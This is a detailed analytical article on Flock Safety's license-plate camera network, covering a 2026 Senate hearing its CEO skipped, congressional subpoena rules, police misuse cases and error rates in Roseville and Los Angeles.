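Police chiefs who use the cameras mostly defend them by citing cases. The best known is the fatal shooting at Brown University in Rhode Island. Duffy reported in *The tech firm that helped police find the Brown shooting suspect* that Oscar Perez, the police chief in Providence, credited Flock's cameras and technology with helping to locate the suspect. She had interviewed Langley about the privacy complaints hours earlier, and he thought the case showed the technology's value.

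Stricter rules that require a case code and limit data retention to seven days would rarely hinder detectives hunting a gunman, because they have a case number and search within days. The rules could hinder police more when a case goes cold or when they do not yet know what they are looking for. Flock's supporters also cite the arrest of a former North Carolina police officer who, authorities said, had threatened a mass shooting at a festival in Louisiana. Police used the cameras to track him, but a grand jury later declined to bring charges, so it is hard to say what the search prevented.

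Chuck Wexler, who runs the Police Executive Research Forum, a Washington think tank, was more guarded. He told Rankin and Lauer that a community has a legitimate interest in both how police use information and how well they prevent crime. He thought a balance was "more likely to come from department policy than company changes". His comments favor the cameras but offer little support for Flock's August announcement.

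FBI director Patel was the most senior official to defend the practice. He told the Judiciary Committee that the bureau works with local jurisdictions case by case, and gave the Brown University shooting and "chasing down child predators" as examples.

If the FBI works that way, its access differs from the 2025 pilots, in which federal agents could run searches themselves. A local department can refuse a request from the FBI. However, Patel spoke only for the FBI, not for Customs and Border Protection or the other agencies in the pilots. He also did not say how many cases there were, and "case by case" could describe ten requests a year or ten thousand. When a local officer runs a search for the FBI, the audit log may show only that officer's name, so even the town that owns the cameras could have trouble counting the FBI's requests.

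## The hearing held without the companies

The subcommittee met on the afternoon of September 23 and heard five witnesses, none of whom worked for Flock or its competitors. They were Lindsey Isaacs, the Florida driver whom police had wrongly arrested; Ross Teeple, the sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona; Alasdair Whitney, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm; Benn Jordan, a cybersecurity engineer; and Chad Marlow of the ACLU. Teeple, the only police witness, had announced seven weeks earlier that he was dropping Flock.

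Press reports name two Republicans who spoke, Hawley and Katie Britt of Alabama, and two Democrats, Durbin and Cory Booker of New Jersey. Other senators may have attended, but the committee's page lists only the witnesses. Hawley, as chair, had invited the four chief executives on his own, and his office named no co-signer.

### What the senators argued

Hawley argued that Flock's network is a new kind of problem because police can use AI to search billions of images. He said he was worried about privacy and the presumption of innocence, Roll Call reported. He said that almost everyone in the country has been "scanned and logged as if we are criminals" without being suspected of anything.

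The presumption of innocence is a rule for trials, where the prosecution has to prove guilt, and photographing every passing car does not accuse anyone of a crime. Police need reasonable suspicion to stop a driver, but not to watch a car go by. Hawley was describing a rule he would like to see, which would require the authorities to have some reason before keeping a record of where a person went.

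Durbin largely agreed with him. He said the Constitution does not explicitly mention privacy but courts have inferred a right to it, and he called for a balance between privacy and security. "Congress needs to lead the way," he said. Few in the dispute would object to that, and Flock had already endorsed a federal framework.

Britt said that in Alabama she had seen surveillance cameras help save people in danger and had also seen cases of abuse. She is the only senator in the press accounts who mentioned rescues.

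An exchange involving Booker and Hawley best explains why both parties turned against Flock. Booker asked whether the cameras could help someone track women in states with strict abortion laws, and Marlow replied that it would be easy, Figueroa reported. Hawley has a bill to ban the abortion drug mifepristone, but he agreed with Booker and asked how hard it would be to build a database of people who go to gun shows. He said that with so much data available, the temptation to use it would be "incredible, if not irresistible".

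Marlow told them that people seeking abortions and gun owners "are part of the same community" when it comes to mass surveillance. Booker's worry had some basis, since the Texas officer had reportedly searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. Hawley's gun show example was hypothetical, but a senator can imagine without a documented case what the other party might do with the records once it controls the government. A limit on searches would protect both groups.

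### Isaacs and Teeple

Isaacs told the panel about the 13 days she spent in jail after a Flock camera photographed her car a few miles from a fatal crash. She did not blame the camera alone, saying the picture "became part of an investigation that ultimately led to my arrest". A Flock representative would probably have emphasized that wording, because the camera had correctly recorded where her car was and investigators had drawn the wrong conclusion.

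Teeple complained about the company itself. Some residents of his county worried that the pictures could identify people as well as cars. When he raised this with Flock, he said, the company told him that the resolution was too low to recognize anyone. "I'm looking at camera pictures where I could recognize the person," he told the senators. He accused Flock of "disinformation" and "dishonesty", and *Pinal County sheriff accuses Flock of ‘dishonesty’ about its cameras* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported the accusation.

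Teeple had told county leaders on August 5 that his Fourth Amendment concerns outweighed any benefit from the cameras, according to Weiss (2026), in *Pinal County scraps Flock camera contract over 'serious Fourth Amendment concerns'*. Two weeks later, he still called the cameras "instrumental" in finding a suspect in a hit-and-run that had injured a boy, as Blasius (2026) reported in *Pinal County sheriff*. Giving up a tool that he believed had helped to solve a crime makes him a more persuasive witness on privacy. He could also have told the senators what a sheriff loses by leaving the network, but the press accounts of the hearing don't mention the hit-and-run.

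His dispute with Flock over the pictures would have been easy to settle if Langley had been there. A senator could have shown Langley one of Teeple's photographs and asked whether he could make out the person in it.

### Marlow on how the network grew

Marlow leads the ACLU's campaign against plate readers, "Get The Flock Out". In *Statement of Chad A. Marlow*, Marlow (2026) said that American police have used the technology since the late 1990s, but that it became a national controversy only recently because of venture capital and AI.

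In Marlow's account, investors saw that plate readers could make a great deal of money if companies sold them on a huge scale, which meant more cameras, longer storage and more sharing. Because vendors usually sold to one police department at a time, the national network "crept up on us slowly and silently". This helps explain Hawley's complaint that Congress never authorized it. Thousands of local buyers each made a small decision, and no one had to decide whether the country should have a national network. Marlow's account of the investors' motives is less complete. Flock recently cut its default retention period while it still had investors to please, so growth does not always require keeping more data.

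Marlow wrote that nobody could read through the tens of billions of scans that plate readers produce every month, but that AI can pick out which doctors, churches and political meetings a driver visits. He invited the senators to imagine someone asking for the ten most suspicious vehicles at an event for Hawley or Durbin.

He slightly overstated AI's role. An ordinary database can find every sighting of one plate among billions of records, which is all an officer needs to follow a former girlfriend. AI matters more when the officer has no plate number or wants to find everyone who fits a pattern, which is the danger in Marlow's example of the political event.

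He was most concerned about a chilling effect, in which people who know they are being watched avoid even lawful activities. His example is someone with a drinking problem who is considering attending an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting at a local church every Tuesday at 8 p.m. That person knows that cameras would record the weekly trip and stays home for fear that the government or an insurer might work out the reason for it.

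Thirty days of retained records would show four or five Tuesday visits, which is a pattern, but seven days would show only one, and an observer could learn very little from one evening at a church. An insurer would also have to obtain the records. But Marlow was writing about fear, and a driver who passes a camera on the way to a meeting is unlikely to know how long the town keeps its data.

### What Jordan and Whitney asked Congress to do

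Jordan has warned people about surveillance cameras on his YouTube channel, and he once hacked a Flock camera. He told the subcommittee that Flock does not store its cameras' data securely enough, though he added that the company seemed to have started taking the problem more seriously.

Jordan wanted Congress to require independent security tests and inspections of every private company that supplies surveillance to governments. Flock had hired its own tester, Bishop Fox, and could decide how much of the results to publish. Under a legal requirement, a company could not skip the test in a bad year, and Congress could decide who sees the findings. His case became stronger two days after he made it, when Flock's lawyers disclosed the breach.

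Jordan also asked for "clear, effective and unified federal privacy laws" comparable to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. That law requires organizations to have a legal basis for handling personal data and to keep it no longer than necessary. The regulation would be an incomplete model for plate readers because it exempts police work on crime, which a separate EU directive covers. Congress would need to copy both or write its own rules for police.

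Jordan did not want Congress to write a law about Flock alone. He called the company "a canary in a coal mine" and said the problem "doesn't go away by removing one company from the equation" (Crimmins, 2026, *How do you solve a problem like Flock?*). Marlow agreed, and in his written statement he described the other vendors as "nearly as bad as Flock" and "in some respects" worse.

Whitney asked Congress to protect people's privacy in public places. His firm had just released a model bill that would, among other limits, require a warrant for most searches of past location records. He called the warrant requirement "the bare minimum". He also suggested restricting federal law enforcement funding to states and localities that adopt similar limits. Congress generally cannot tell states how to run their police, but it can attach conditions to grants. A town could still turn down the money to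 avoid the limits on its cameras, so the size of the grant would matter.

Whitney assured the senators that none of the limits would stop police "from finding a missing child or a stolen car". That is plausible for a stolen car, which an alert can find without any search of past records. It is less clear for a missing child, because police may have to search the past day's records to find the car involved. Whether they could do that in time would depend on how quickly a judge can act or how broad the emergency exception is. No one who regularly runs such searches and wants to keep the cameras was there to testify about how much time a warrant would add.

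### Hawley reads Langley's letter aloud

Langley was absent, but Hawley read aloud from the letter Langley had sent. The passages Crimmins reported were more awkward for the company than those in Hawley's press releases. Langley wrote that Flock does not closely oversee how customers use the system, and that they may store photos and videos as they see fit. He also wrote that it is "possible to search for humans in images taken by Flock cameras".

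That sentence partly answers Hawley's written question about biometric tracking, which Langley had not addressed in his August post. Crimmins thought it contradicted Flock's website, where the company says its cameras "are not designed to search for people, scan faces, or track individuals".

Flock told her that the feature works only on its other cameras, not on its plate readers. An officer can search for something visible, such as a shirt color or glasses, but not for a "biometric template", a set of measurements that software could match to one person's face or body. Flock also blocks searches by race, skin tone or ethnicity. Its spokesperson, Paris Lewbel, said the company had shown the feature to Hawley's staff and explained how the two kinds of camera differ.

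This explanation resolves part of the contradiction. Searching for a man in a red shirt doesn't use facial recognition and can't produce a name, but it is still a search for a person. Someone who knows what a former partner wore to work that morning could use it to find her. The statement on Flock's website is accurate only if it refers to the plate readers alone.

Flock's explanation does not settle Teeple's complaint either. He said he could recognize people by looking at the pictures, and a person can do that whether or not the software offers a search. If the pictures came from plate readers, the company's distinction between its cameras would be no defense.

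Hawley drew a broader conclusion from the letter. "There are no controls on them," he said of the cameras, adding that they were open to almost anyone who subscribed. This was an exaggeration, since his own office later credited Flock with "some guardrails". If Lewbel is right, Hawley also had a fuller explanation of the human search than he gave at the hearing. Flock had to correct him through a reporter afterward.

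### The empty seats

Hawley told the hearing that he had invited Flock's chief executive, who did not appear. DiRienzo (2026) called the executives "no-shows" in *Senate hearing targets Flock Safety as officers face misuse charges*, a report for an Atlanta television station. Neither Figueroa nor Roll Call reports that any senator threatened a subpoena.

By staying away, Langley avoided awkward questions that senators could have asked about when Flock began to offer searches for people, how many towns have the cameras that allow them, and whether those towns knew what they were buying. A written reply can omit these details, and senators cannot immediately follow up to ask for them.

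But Langley also left claims against his company unanswered. Marlow told the panel that Flock never admits that none of its security procedures "do anything to protect against the misuse of its system". In reply, Langley could have pointed to the recent arrests of the Georgia deputies. The ACLU itself had earlier said only that those arrests did not show how many offenders Flock's tool misses.

The hearing also lacked a police chief who relies on the cameras and would defend them. Durbin wanted to balance privacy against security, but the only police witness had already decided that the cameras were not worth it. A detective could have described a case that depended on a search of old records, and the senators could have asked how much a warrant requirement or a seven-day limit would have hurt it. Without that testimony, they heard a good deal about the cameras' harm to privacy but little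 about the crimes that would go unsolved if the cameras were restricted.

The absence of Flock's competitors attracted less attention, though it may matter as much for legislation. Crimmins wrote that many cities are replacing Flock with another vendor, and that Axon and Motorola Solutions sell technology that does the same or similar things. A town that leaves Flock for Axon over privacy needs to know how Axon handles searches, storage and sharing, and Axon's chief executive would have been the obvious person to ask.

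### Letters from other senators

Four senators wrote letters separately from Hawley around the time of the hearing. Adam Schiff and Ron Wyden, both Democrats, had written to Langley the week before to ask what Flock does to prevent misuse, which Hawley's annex already covered in more detail. Their letter made it harder for Flock to treat the investigation as one Republican's project.

Britt and Raphael Warnock of Georgia, where Flock is based, wrote to the Justice Department instead. They said that "appropriate safeguards are necessary to protect against unauthorized access and abuse" of plate-reader data. They wanted federal funding to come with oversight so that the money would not help officers misuse the system. Reason's *As police misuse flock cameras, 2 senators from opposite parties demand more* (2026) presents the two as an unlikely pair who both want more protection from bad police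 officers.

Their approach has a practical advantage over Hawley's. Langley could decline an invitation, but a police department that wants a federal grant has to accept its conditions. The Justice Department could set some of those conditions without new legislation, but they would not apply to a town that pays for its cameras entirely from local taxes. No reply to either letter appears in press coverage of the hearing.

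Wyden had been pressing Flock for longer than any of them. In October 2025 he accused the company of misleading communities in Oregon, his home state, by promising to block searches related to immigration enforcement and abortion. He told Langley that abuses of the product were "not only likely, but inevitable", Biometric Update reported. He also wrote that Flock was "unable and uninterested in preventing them". The city of Eugene, Oregon, later voted to switch off its cameras while it reconsidered them.

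The following month, Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the Federal Trade Commission about Flock's logins. They cited a public database from the security firm Hudson Rock, which showed that thieves had stolen passwords for at least 35 Flock customer accounts. Someone on a Russian-language crime forum had reportedly offered to sell access to Flock accounts. In Illinois, members of a federal drug task force had run searches under a local detective's login, and Flock's system had neither detected nor blocked the searches.

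A single login could be enough to search billions of scans from across the country, so the 35 accounts were a danger even though they were few for a company with more than 5,000 police departments as customers. The two lawmakers reminded the commission that it had already acted against Uber and three other companies for failing to require multi-factor authentication.

They also objected to the kind of second proof of identity that Flock accepted. A thief can trick an officer into entering a texted code on a fake login page, then immediately use it on the real site. Methods such as a physical security key resist this trick by checking that the site is genuine before they respond. Flock made multi-factor authentication compulsory about nine months after the letter. That met the lawmakers' main demand without a hearing, though only partly if officers can still use text-message codes.

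## Whether written answers were enough

Langley had no legal duty to testify on September 23, because Hawley had only invited him. Whether he should have gone anyway depends mostly on what senators could have learned from him in person but not in writing.

The petition website Civic Shout took the firmest public position. Its *Tell Congress*, posted after the hearing, argued that "voluntary answers are not enough" and asked Congress to subpoena Langley and make him testify under oath. Coverage of the hearing includes no public argument from Flock for answering by letter, so the case for the letter has to rest on the Senate's rules and the record of other hearings.

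### What a hearing adds

The main advantage of a hearing is that senators can ask follow-up questions. Flock has said that its cameras aided about a million police investigations and helped find around 10,000 missing people, Axios reported. The company could give those numbers in a letter without explaining them, but a senator at a hearing could ask what "aided" means and whether Flock counts a case in which an officer ran one search and found nothing. Each such exchange could take weeks by letter, if the company replied at all.

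A hearing also lets senators question the person who runs the company. Hoodline's *Grassley sets June showdown drags Big Tech bosses to Capitol hot seat* (2026), an article about child safety online, explained that senators wanted to hear from chief executives instead of getting "carefully lawyered statements from lower-ranking executives". A chief executive can make promises on the spot. For example, Langley could have agreed in front of the senators to publish a yearly count of misuse.

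Hearings are normally public, while a letter becomes public only if someone releases it. Hawley read parts of Flock's letter aloud and his office summarized a little more, so the public mostly knows the passages he chose. That has little to do with Langley's absence, since either Hawley or Flock could publish the whole letter.

State legislators in West Virginia also wanted more than written answers from Flock. Company representatives went to Charleston, the state capital, for legislative meetings in August. In early October, four members of a state House committee wrote to Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, because they were not satisfied with the information they had received since then and wanted the representatives back for questioning in November, according to News and Sentinel's *House Republicans summon Flock Safety to hearings in November* (2026). This suggests that written follow-up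 was a poor substitute for questioning, but also that one appearance had not resolved the legislators' concerns.

The West Virginia legislators asked for representatives of the company, while Hawley invited only chief executives. The head of security or the chief legal officer would probably have been a better witness than Langley for many of Hawley's questions.

### Where a letter works better

Hawley had asked for error rates, yearly counts of misuse and the number of customers who keep records longer than the default. Few chief executives know such figures by heart, so Langley would probably have promised to send them later. Senators also routinely send witnesses more written questions after a hearing. The subcommittee would have needed written answers to these questions whether or not he testified.

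Information that Flock gives Congress outside a hearing can also have consequences. When Wyden and Representative Krishnamoorthi wrote to the Federal Trade Commission in November 2025, they cited what the company had told Congress that August in describing its national network search.

The short notice is a better excuse than it may seem. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Rules of Procedure* require hearings, including subcommittee hearings, to be announced publicly at least seven days ahead. The chair can shorten this for good cause if the ranking member consents. Hawley announced the hearing five days ahead, so Durbin presumably agreed. Witnesses must also submit a written statement at least 24 hours before the hearing, which would have given Langley a weekend, a Monday and part of a Tuesday to prepare one. But the chair can let a witness who misses that deadline answer questions without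 an opening statement.

Other executives have had more notice. In May 2026, Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the full Judiciary Committee, invited the heads of Meta, Alphabet, TikTok and Snap to a hearing the following month, according to the Miami Herald's *Tech CEOs invited to US Capitol to testify about children's online safety*. If Hawley had given Langley three weeks, the company could hardly have blamed the schedule. Langley could also have proposed a later date, though no account of the hearing mentions that he did.

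Senators also stage hearings for effect. Hawley's hearing had Flock's name in its title, and Isaacs and Teeple were among its witnesses. A chief executive could expect senators to spend some of their limited time on speeches, and a clumsy answer might end up in campaign advertisements six weeks before an election. Langley had good reason to want to avoid this, but the public had less reason to be content with his absence.

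### False statements in an unsworn letter

The petition stressed the importance of the oath. Witnesses at Senate hearings usually swear to tell the truth, and one who knowingly lies about something important can be charged with perjury, which carries up to five years in prison.

But lying in an unsworn letter can also be a crime. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code forbids knowingly and willfully making a false statement to the federal government that is material, meaning it could influence the decision or inquiry in question. For Congress, the law covers any investigation that a committee or subcommittee conducts under its authority and in line with the chamber's rules. The usual maximum sentence is also five years.

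Prosecutors have applied this law to false statements in a letter. In 2018 Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's personal lawyer, pleaded guilty to making false statements to Congress. He had lied in a letter to the House and Senate intelligence committees about how long a project to build a Trump tower in Moscow had gone on.

Hawley opened his investigation in the subcommittee's name, so the law probably covers Flock's reply. A defense lawyer might argue that a letter from one chairman is not an investigation by the subcommittee, but the hearing would make that argument harder to win. Nothing in the press coverage suggests that Flock's reply contained a deliberate lie.

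The oath therefore adds less than the petition implies. A letter mainly makes it easier to leave things out. Section 1001 also forbids concealing important facts through a trick or scheme, but a company that skips a voluntary question is unlikely to break the law. Flock answered only some of Hawley's questions. At a hearing, Langley would have had to decline to answer the rest in public.

### How the committee could compel Langley

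Hawley cannot issue a subpoena on his own. Under the Judiciary Committee's current rules, only the chair of the full committee can issue one, with either the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote. A subpoena can require a witness to attend a subcommittee hearing, so Hawley could keep his investigation, but he would first have to persuade Grassley.

Axios reported that Hawley would need the agreement of the Democratic leadership on his subcommittee. That is roughly right in practice, because Durbin is the ranking member of both the subcommittee and the full committee. If Durbin refused, Grassley could still seek a committee vote, and Republicans hold the majority.

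The minority could make such a vote difficult. The committee needs nine members present to do business, including at least two from the minority. If a senator objects to ending debate, the committee needs twelve votes to end it, including at least one from the minority. Democrats would probably not unite against a subpoena for Langley, given what Durbin and Booker said at the hearing, but press accounts do not report either of them calling for one.

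Many House committees let their chairs issue subpoenas, often without anyone else's agreement, according to *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), a guide by the law firm Covington. Few Senate chairs can issue them alone. A LexBlog comparison of the rules in force in 2019 and 2020 found only one who could, the chair of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

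If Langley ignored a subpoena, the committee could not punish him itself. It would have to ask the full Senate to act, and the Senate has two main options:

- The Senate can vote to refer the refusal to the US attorney in Washington as criminal contempt of Congress. The law tells the prosecutor to take the case to a grand jury, although the Justice Department has sometimes declined to do so. A conviction carries between one and twelve months in jail.
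- The Senate can direct its own lawyers to sue in federal court. If a judge orders the witness to comply and he still refuses, the judge can hold him in contempt of court and jail him until he does.

The Senate can also have its sergeant at arms arrest a witness, but it has not done so since the 1930s.

The Senate's two main ways to enforce a subpoena, a lawsuit and criminal contempt, are both slow. In March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of the classified advertising site Backpage, who had defied a subpoena for documents. The courts took about six months to clear the way for enforcement. In September 2024 the Senate unanimously held Ralph de la Torre, the head of the hospital company Steward Health Care, in criminal contempt after he skipped a hearing despite a subpoena. Support from both parties matters because a determined minority can block most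 resolutions on the Senate floor.

A subpoena also does not guarantee answers. It can force a witness to appear, but he may still invoke his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination or say that he does not know.

A subpoena for documents might be more useful to Hawley than one for Langley. The committee's rule covers attendance and records but does not mention written answers, so Grassley probably could not use it to make Flock answer all ten of Hawley's questions. But he could use it to demand the internal files on misuse, the accuracy tests and the list of customers' retention settings. The subcommittee's staff could work out many of the answers from those records.

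The rules also allow a deposition, in which staff from both parties question a witness under oath, normally in private. Staff could ask follow-up questions and spend an hour on how Flock counts errors, but the public would have to wait for the committee to release a transcript. A deposition seems a better way to get the technical facts than a letter or a hearing, though it would be less useful to a senator who wants to draw attention to the issue.

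### The executives of 2024 and Sam Altman

The Judiciary Committee has previously forced technology executives to testify. In November 2023 Durbin, then its chairman, and Lindsey Graham, then its senior Republican, announced subpoenas for the heads of Discord, Snap and X, who had refused to testify about child safety. Discord and X would not accept the subpoenas on their executives' behalf, so the committee asked the US Marshals Service to deliver them. The heads of Meta and TikTok agreed to testify without subpoenas.

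A photograph in 560 The Answer's *Tech CEOs summoned to Congress for another hearing on social media's risks* shows all five testifying on January 31, 2024. Hawley asked Meta's Mark Zuckerberg whether he would apologize to families in the audience whose children had been harmed on social media. Zuckerberg stood, turned to them and said he was sorry for what they had been through.

Both sides of the argument about Langley could cite that moment. No letter would have produced it, and the families had wanted to hear from Zuckerberg for years. But it was also theater, and senators learned nothing from it about how Meta's products work. Two years later, Grassley invited Zuckerberg back to discuss the same subject.

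The 2023 subpoenas had the support of the committee's senior senator from each party, as its rule now requires, so the companies had little to gain by waiting for the parties to disagree. Hawley and Durbin seem to agree about as closely on Flock, so there may well be enough votes for a subpoena.

Hawley's invitation to OpenAI's Sam Altman went worse than the one to Langley. Altman never replied, according to Hawley's office. The invitation came from a Homeland Security subcommittee that Hawley chairs, so the Judiciary Committee's rules did not apply. The Congressional Record (2025) printed rules for one Homeland Security subcommittee that let a subpoena go ahead unless the ranking member objects within two working days. Even after an objection, the subcommittee can approve the subpoena by a vote. If Hawley's subcommittee has the same rule, he could have subpoenaed Altman more easily than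 Langley.

With both companies, Hawley turned to legislation. Around the time of the hearing that Altman missed, he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill to make the companies behind AI agents liable for hacking. A week after the Flock hearing, he announced the Stop Flock Abuse Act. Executives could reasonably conclude from these cases that ignoring Hawley's invitations carries little immediate risk, though it may give them less say in the bills he writes.

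Hawley has been quicker to ask for subpoenas in the past. In November 2024, the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, and the FBI director, Christopher Wray, insisted on a classified session instead of a public Senate hearing. Hawley called on the committee's Democratic chairman to subpoena them for public testimony, as Hagstrom (2024) reported for Fox News. He was in the minority then, so he could make the demand without having to secure votes or enforce the subpoenas.

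### No subpoena by early December

As of December 6, 2026, despite the petition, there was no public sign that the committee had subpoenaed Langley, that Hawley had invited him again, or that Langley had testified to Congress since the hearing. Any senator can introduce a bill alone, but to subpoena Langley, Hawley would have needed Grassley's help and probably Durbin's, and enforcing the subpoena might then have taken months.

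## How often the system is misused or wrong

Flock has not published a count of misuse or a rate of wrong alerts, so Hawley's letter relied on five individual cases. In two, someone with access to the system used it for personal reasons. In the other three, police arrested innocent drivers or the drivers' cars set off alerts, and a misread plate caused only one of these cases.

### How two cases of misuse came to light

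Josue Ayala, a Milwaukee police officer, searched for his girlfriend's plate 124 times and her former boyfriend's 55 times between March 26 and May 26, 2025, according to Wisconsin Law Journal's (2026) account of the criminal complaint. FOX6 News' *Flock search misuse* (2026) reverses the two counts, but the total is still 179, almost three searches a day. Ayala gave "investigation" as his reason each time. In June 2026 he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, and in July a judge sentenced him to a year of probation and a $500 fine.

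The former boyfriend found the searches by looking up his own plate on HaveIBeenFlocked.com, and he complained to the police. The website collects audit data that some local governments have made public, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. The audit log had recorded the searches, as it was designed to, but Ayala's department did not act until a victim complained. Hawley called the former boyfriend a private citizen, but restraining order requests described by TMJ4 suggest that he was a Milwaukee police officer too.

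Detectives checked only two months of Ayala's searches. His former girlfriend told the court that he had tracked her long after they broke up, so the true total may be higher than 179.

A driver can catch an officer this way only if the agency publishes the plates its officers searched for. But departments have a good reason to leave them out, because publishing them could warn a suspect that police are looking for his car.

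Police in St. Charles County, Missouri, discovered misuse within their own department. Flock representatives told the chief, Kurt Frisz, about a tool that scans the audit log for suspicious patterns, and two days later he learned that a civilian employee had an abnormal pattern of searches. KCUR's *A Missouri police department axes Flock cameras after staffer's 'egregious misuse'* (2026) reported that the employee admitted searching for personal reasons and resigned after receiving a termination notice. The department found no other suspicious users in records going back to January 1.

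This is good evidence for Flock's claim that software can catch misuse. The tool was probably Audit Assistance, which Flock had released four months earlier, so the department might have caught the employee sooner if it had known about the tool. Frisz dropped Flock anyway and kept plate readers from another vendor, which he said offered better checks.

In both cases the evidence was in the log, but someone had to look at it. The inspector general for the Los Angeles police found that officers type case details into free-form boxes, which makes misuse much harder to spot. Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers, described a worse example in City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute. Officers in one Missouri city had explained 85 percent of their searches with a single word.

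People who check searches for misuse can also misuse the system themselves. Prosecutors charged a Milwaukee internal-affairs detective, who had worked on a colleague's misuse case, with running 20 improper searches. He had labeled them "test" or "training", Mourtgos and Adams wrote.

Josh Thomas of Flock told PBS that misuse is rare (Solman, 2026, *Police cameras help solve crimes, but spark privacy debate*). The Washington Post has counted at least 50 officers charged with or accused of misusing plate readers, according to Mourtgos and Adams. That is a small number for a network of this size, but it includes only officers who came under suspicion.

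Misuse of older police databases has been suspected far more often than it has been punished. In 2013 Minnesota's legislative auditor found that over half of the 11,000 people who used the state's police databases had made searches that suggested misuse. The Associated Press later counted only about 325 cases nationwide, over three years, in which police officers or employees lost their jobs or were suspended for misusing such databases. The Minnesota figure probably overstates actual misuse, since a suspicious search may turn out to be legitimate, but the number of people punished almost certainly understates it.

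### The arrest of Lindsey Isaacs

WFTV's *Lindsey Isaacs calls license plate readers dangerous at Senate subcommittee* (2026) confirms that the Florida woman who spent 13 days in jail is Lindsey Isaacs, who testified at the hearing. Troopers arrested her in April 2026 over a crash on Interstate 4 that killed three people in October 2025. She faced three counts of vehicular homicide, three of leaving the scene of a fatal crash, and two involving serious injury. By May 22, prosecutors had decided not to pursue any of the charges, according to News 6's *No charges for driver after I-4 crash leaves 3 dead* (2026).

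FOX 35 Orlando's *Wrongful hit-and-run arrest* reported that the camera photographed Isaacs's black Dodge Durango two minutes before the crash and about three miles west of it. Nobody has suggested that the camera misread her plate or recorded the wrong time.

Investigators inferred the rest. One witness thought the car that caused the crash was a black Durango, though he had seen it only briefly, at night. A 911 caller said it was maroon and gave part of a plate number that did not match Isaacs's. Another witness had the full plate number of a different driver, whom prosecutors later charged. Troopers relied heavily on the first witness, and Isaacs's arrest report omits the maroon car and the other two witnesses' plate numbers. Investigators had also found maroon paint on one of the damaged vehicles, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026).

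The camera record should have made troopers doubt their theory. Isaacs would have had to average 90 miles per hour to cover three miles in two minutes. That was possible if she was speeding, as troopers believed, but FOX 35 Orlando's *New suspect charged after wrongful arrest in deadly Flagler County crash* reported that, according to her lawyer, she had already driven well past the scene when the crash happened. If so, she would also have had to turn around.

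Florida Highway Patrol troopers had Isaacs's car in an evidence lot for six months before they arrested her for a deadly hit-and-run. They wrote that the car had what looked like "smudge or rub marks", but another Highway Patrol team later found no crash damage. Isaacs has sued the agency, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida Woman wrongly arrested for deadly hit-and-run shares experience*.

The police work was therefore at fault, but the network contributed by showing troopers a record of a black Durango near the crash. They then gave too little weight to evidence that pointed to someone else. Even a perfect plate reader would not prevent such a mistake, and the record of Isaacs's car would count as a success in an accuracy test.

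### Misread plates in Roseville

Police in Roseville, California, near Sacramento, received 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles in 2023 and 2024. According to the department, 1,011 of them (71 percent) came from misread plates and 416 were correct. Business Insider obtained the records behind these figures, according to Carscoops (2026).

These false alerts came from misread plates. The software confused similar characters, and some pictures were blurry. It repeatedly read a 9 as an 8 on one driver's plate and flagged his car as stolen. A driver like him can set off a false alert on every trip, so the 1,011 misreads probably involved fewer than 1,011 drivers.

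The 71 percent figure is the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of plates the cameras misread. Suppose a department's cameras make 1,000,000 scans, including 200 of wanted cars, and the system flags all 200. If 0.05 percent of the other 999,800 scans trigger a false alert, police get about 500 false alerts. About 71 percent of their 700 alerts are then wrong, even though the system handled 99.95 percent of all scans correctly.

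The share of alerts that are wrong depends heavily on how rare wanted cars are. If 2,000 of the million scans were of wanted cars, the same system would be wrong in only about 20 percent of its alerts.

Most misread plates never cause an alert, because the wrong number must also match a plate on the list. Flock has at various times claimed 93 to 99 percent accuracy, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. Software that reads 95 percent of plates correctly would misread about 50,000 in a million scans. If one in 100 of those matched a listed plate, police would again get 500 false alerts. Jalopnik's headline, which ends "29% Of The Time", confuses the share of correct alerts with the share of correctly read plates.

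Roseville's figures are much harder to reconcile with Langley's claim, in his August 13 post, of fewer than nine reported errors per million alerts. At that rate, it would take more than 112 million alerts to produce the 1,011 errors that Roseville found in 1,427 alerts. Flock blames the city's older hardware and its choice to mount the cameras higher and farther from traffic than recommended. That may explain why Roseville did worse than most customers, but it can hardly explain so large a gap. A more likely explanation is that police rarely report false alerts to Flock, whereas Roseville reviewed its alerts and counted the errors.

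Roseville says none of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher first compares the photograph with the listed plate and asks the agency that listed it whether police still want the car. An officer then has to see the plate on the road and read it back to the dispatcher. The city had between one and two misreads a day, few enough for staff to make these checks. A department that gets many more alerts, or is less patient, might skip a step.

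Cameras in Roseville also missed some wanted cars. A missed car triggers no alert, so the 71 percent figure does not measure how often this happened.

### Outdated lists in Los Angeles

The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covered alerts from August and September 2025. For 161 alerts, the software read the plates correctly and officers confirmed that they matched the list, but officers later found that the cars were not stolen. All the alerts reviewed came from Axon cameras inside police cars. Flock supplied the department with other cameras and the software for searching Axon's records.

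The inspector general warned that a plate can stay on the list after police recover the car. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* quotes the department's response, which said the errors generally came from other jurisdictions or owners being slow to clear a plate. In California's state database, a stolen car stays listed until the agency that entered it removes it. Los Angeles police officers can also add plates to their own list, where entries expire after three days, but the county sheriff's entries don't expire automatically.

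A camera company cannot clear those records, and a better camera would only find wrongly listed cars more reliably. Roseville's call to the agency that listed the plate would catch some of these errors, but not those where that agency had failed to update its own records.

The 404 Media headline implies that police pulled over all 161 drivers, but the inspector general does not say how many they stopped. He does report that 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests were high-risk, meaning that officers typically draw their weapons and order people out of the car. An officer who trusts an outdated list could stop the car's owner in the same dangerous way.

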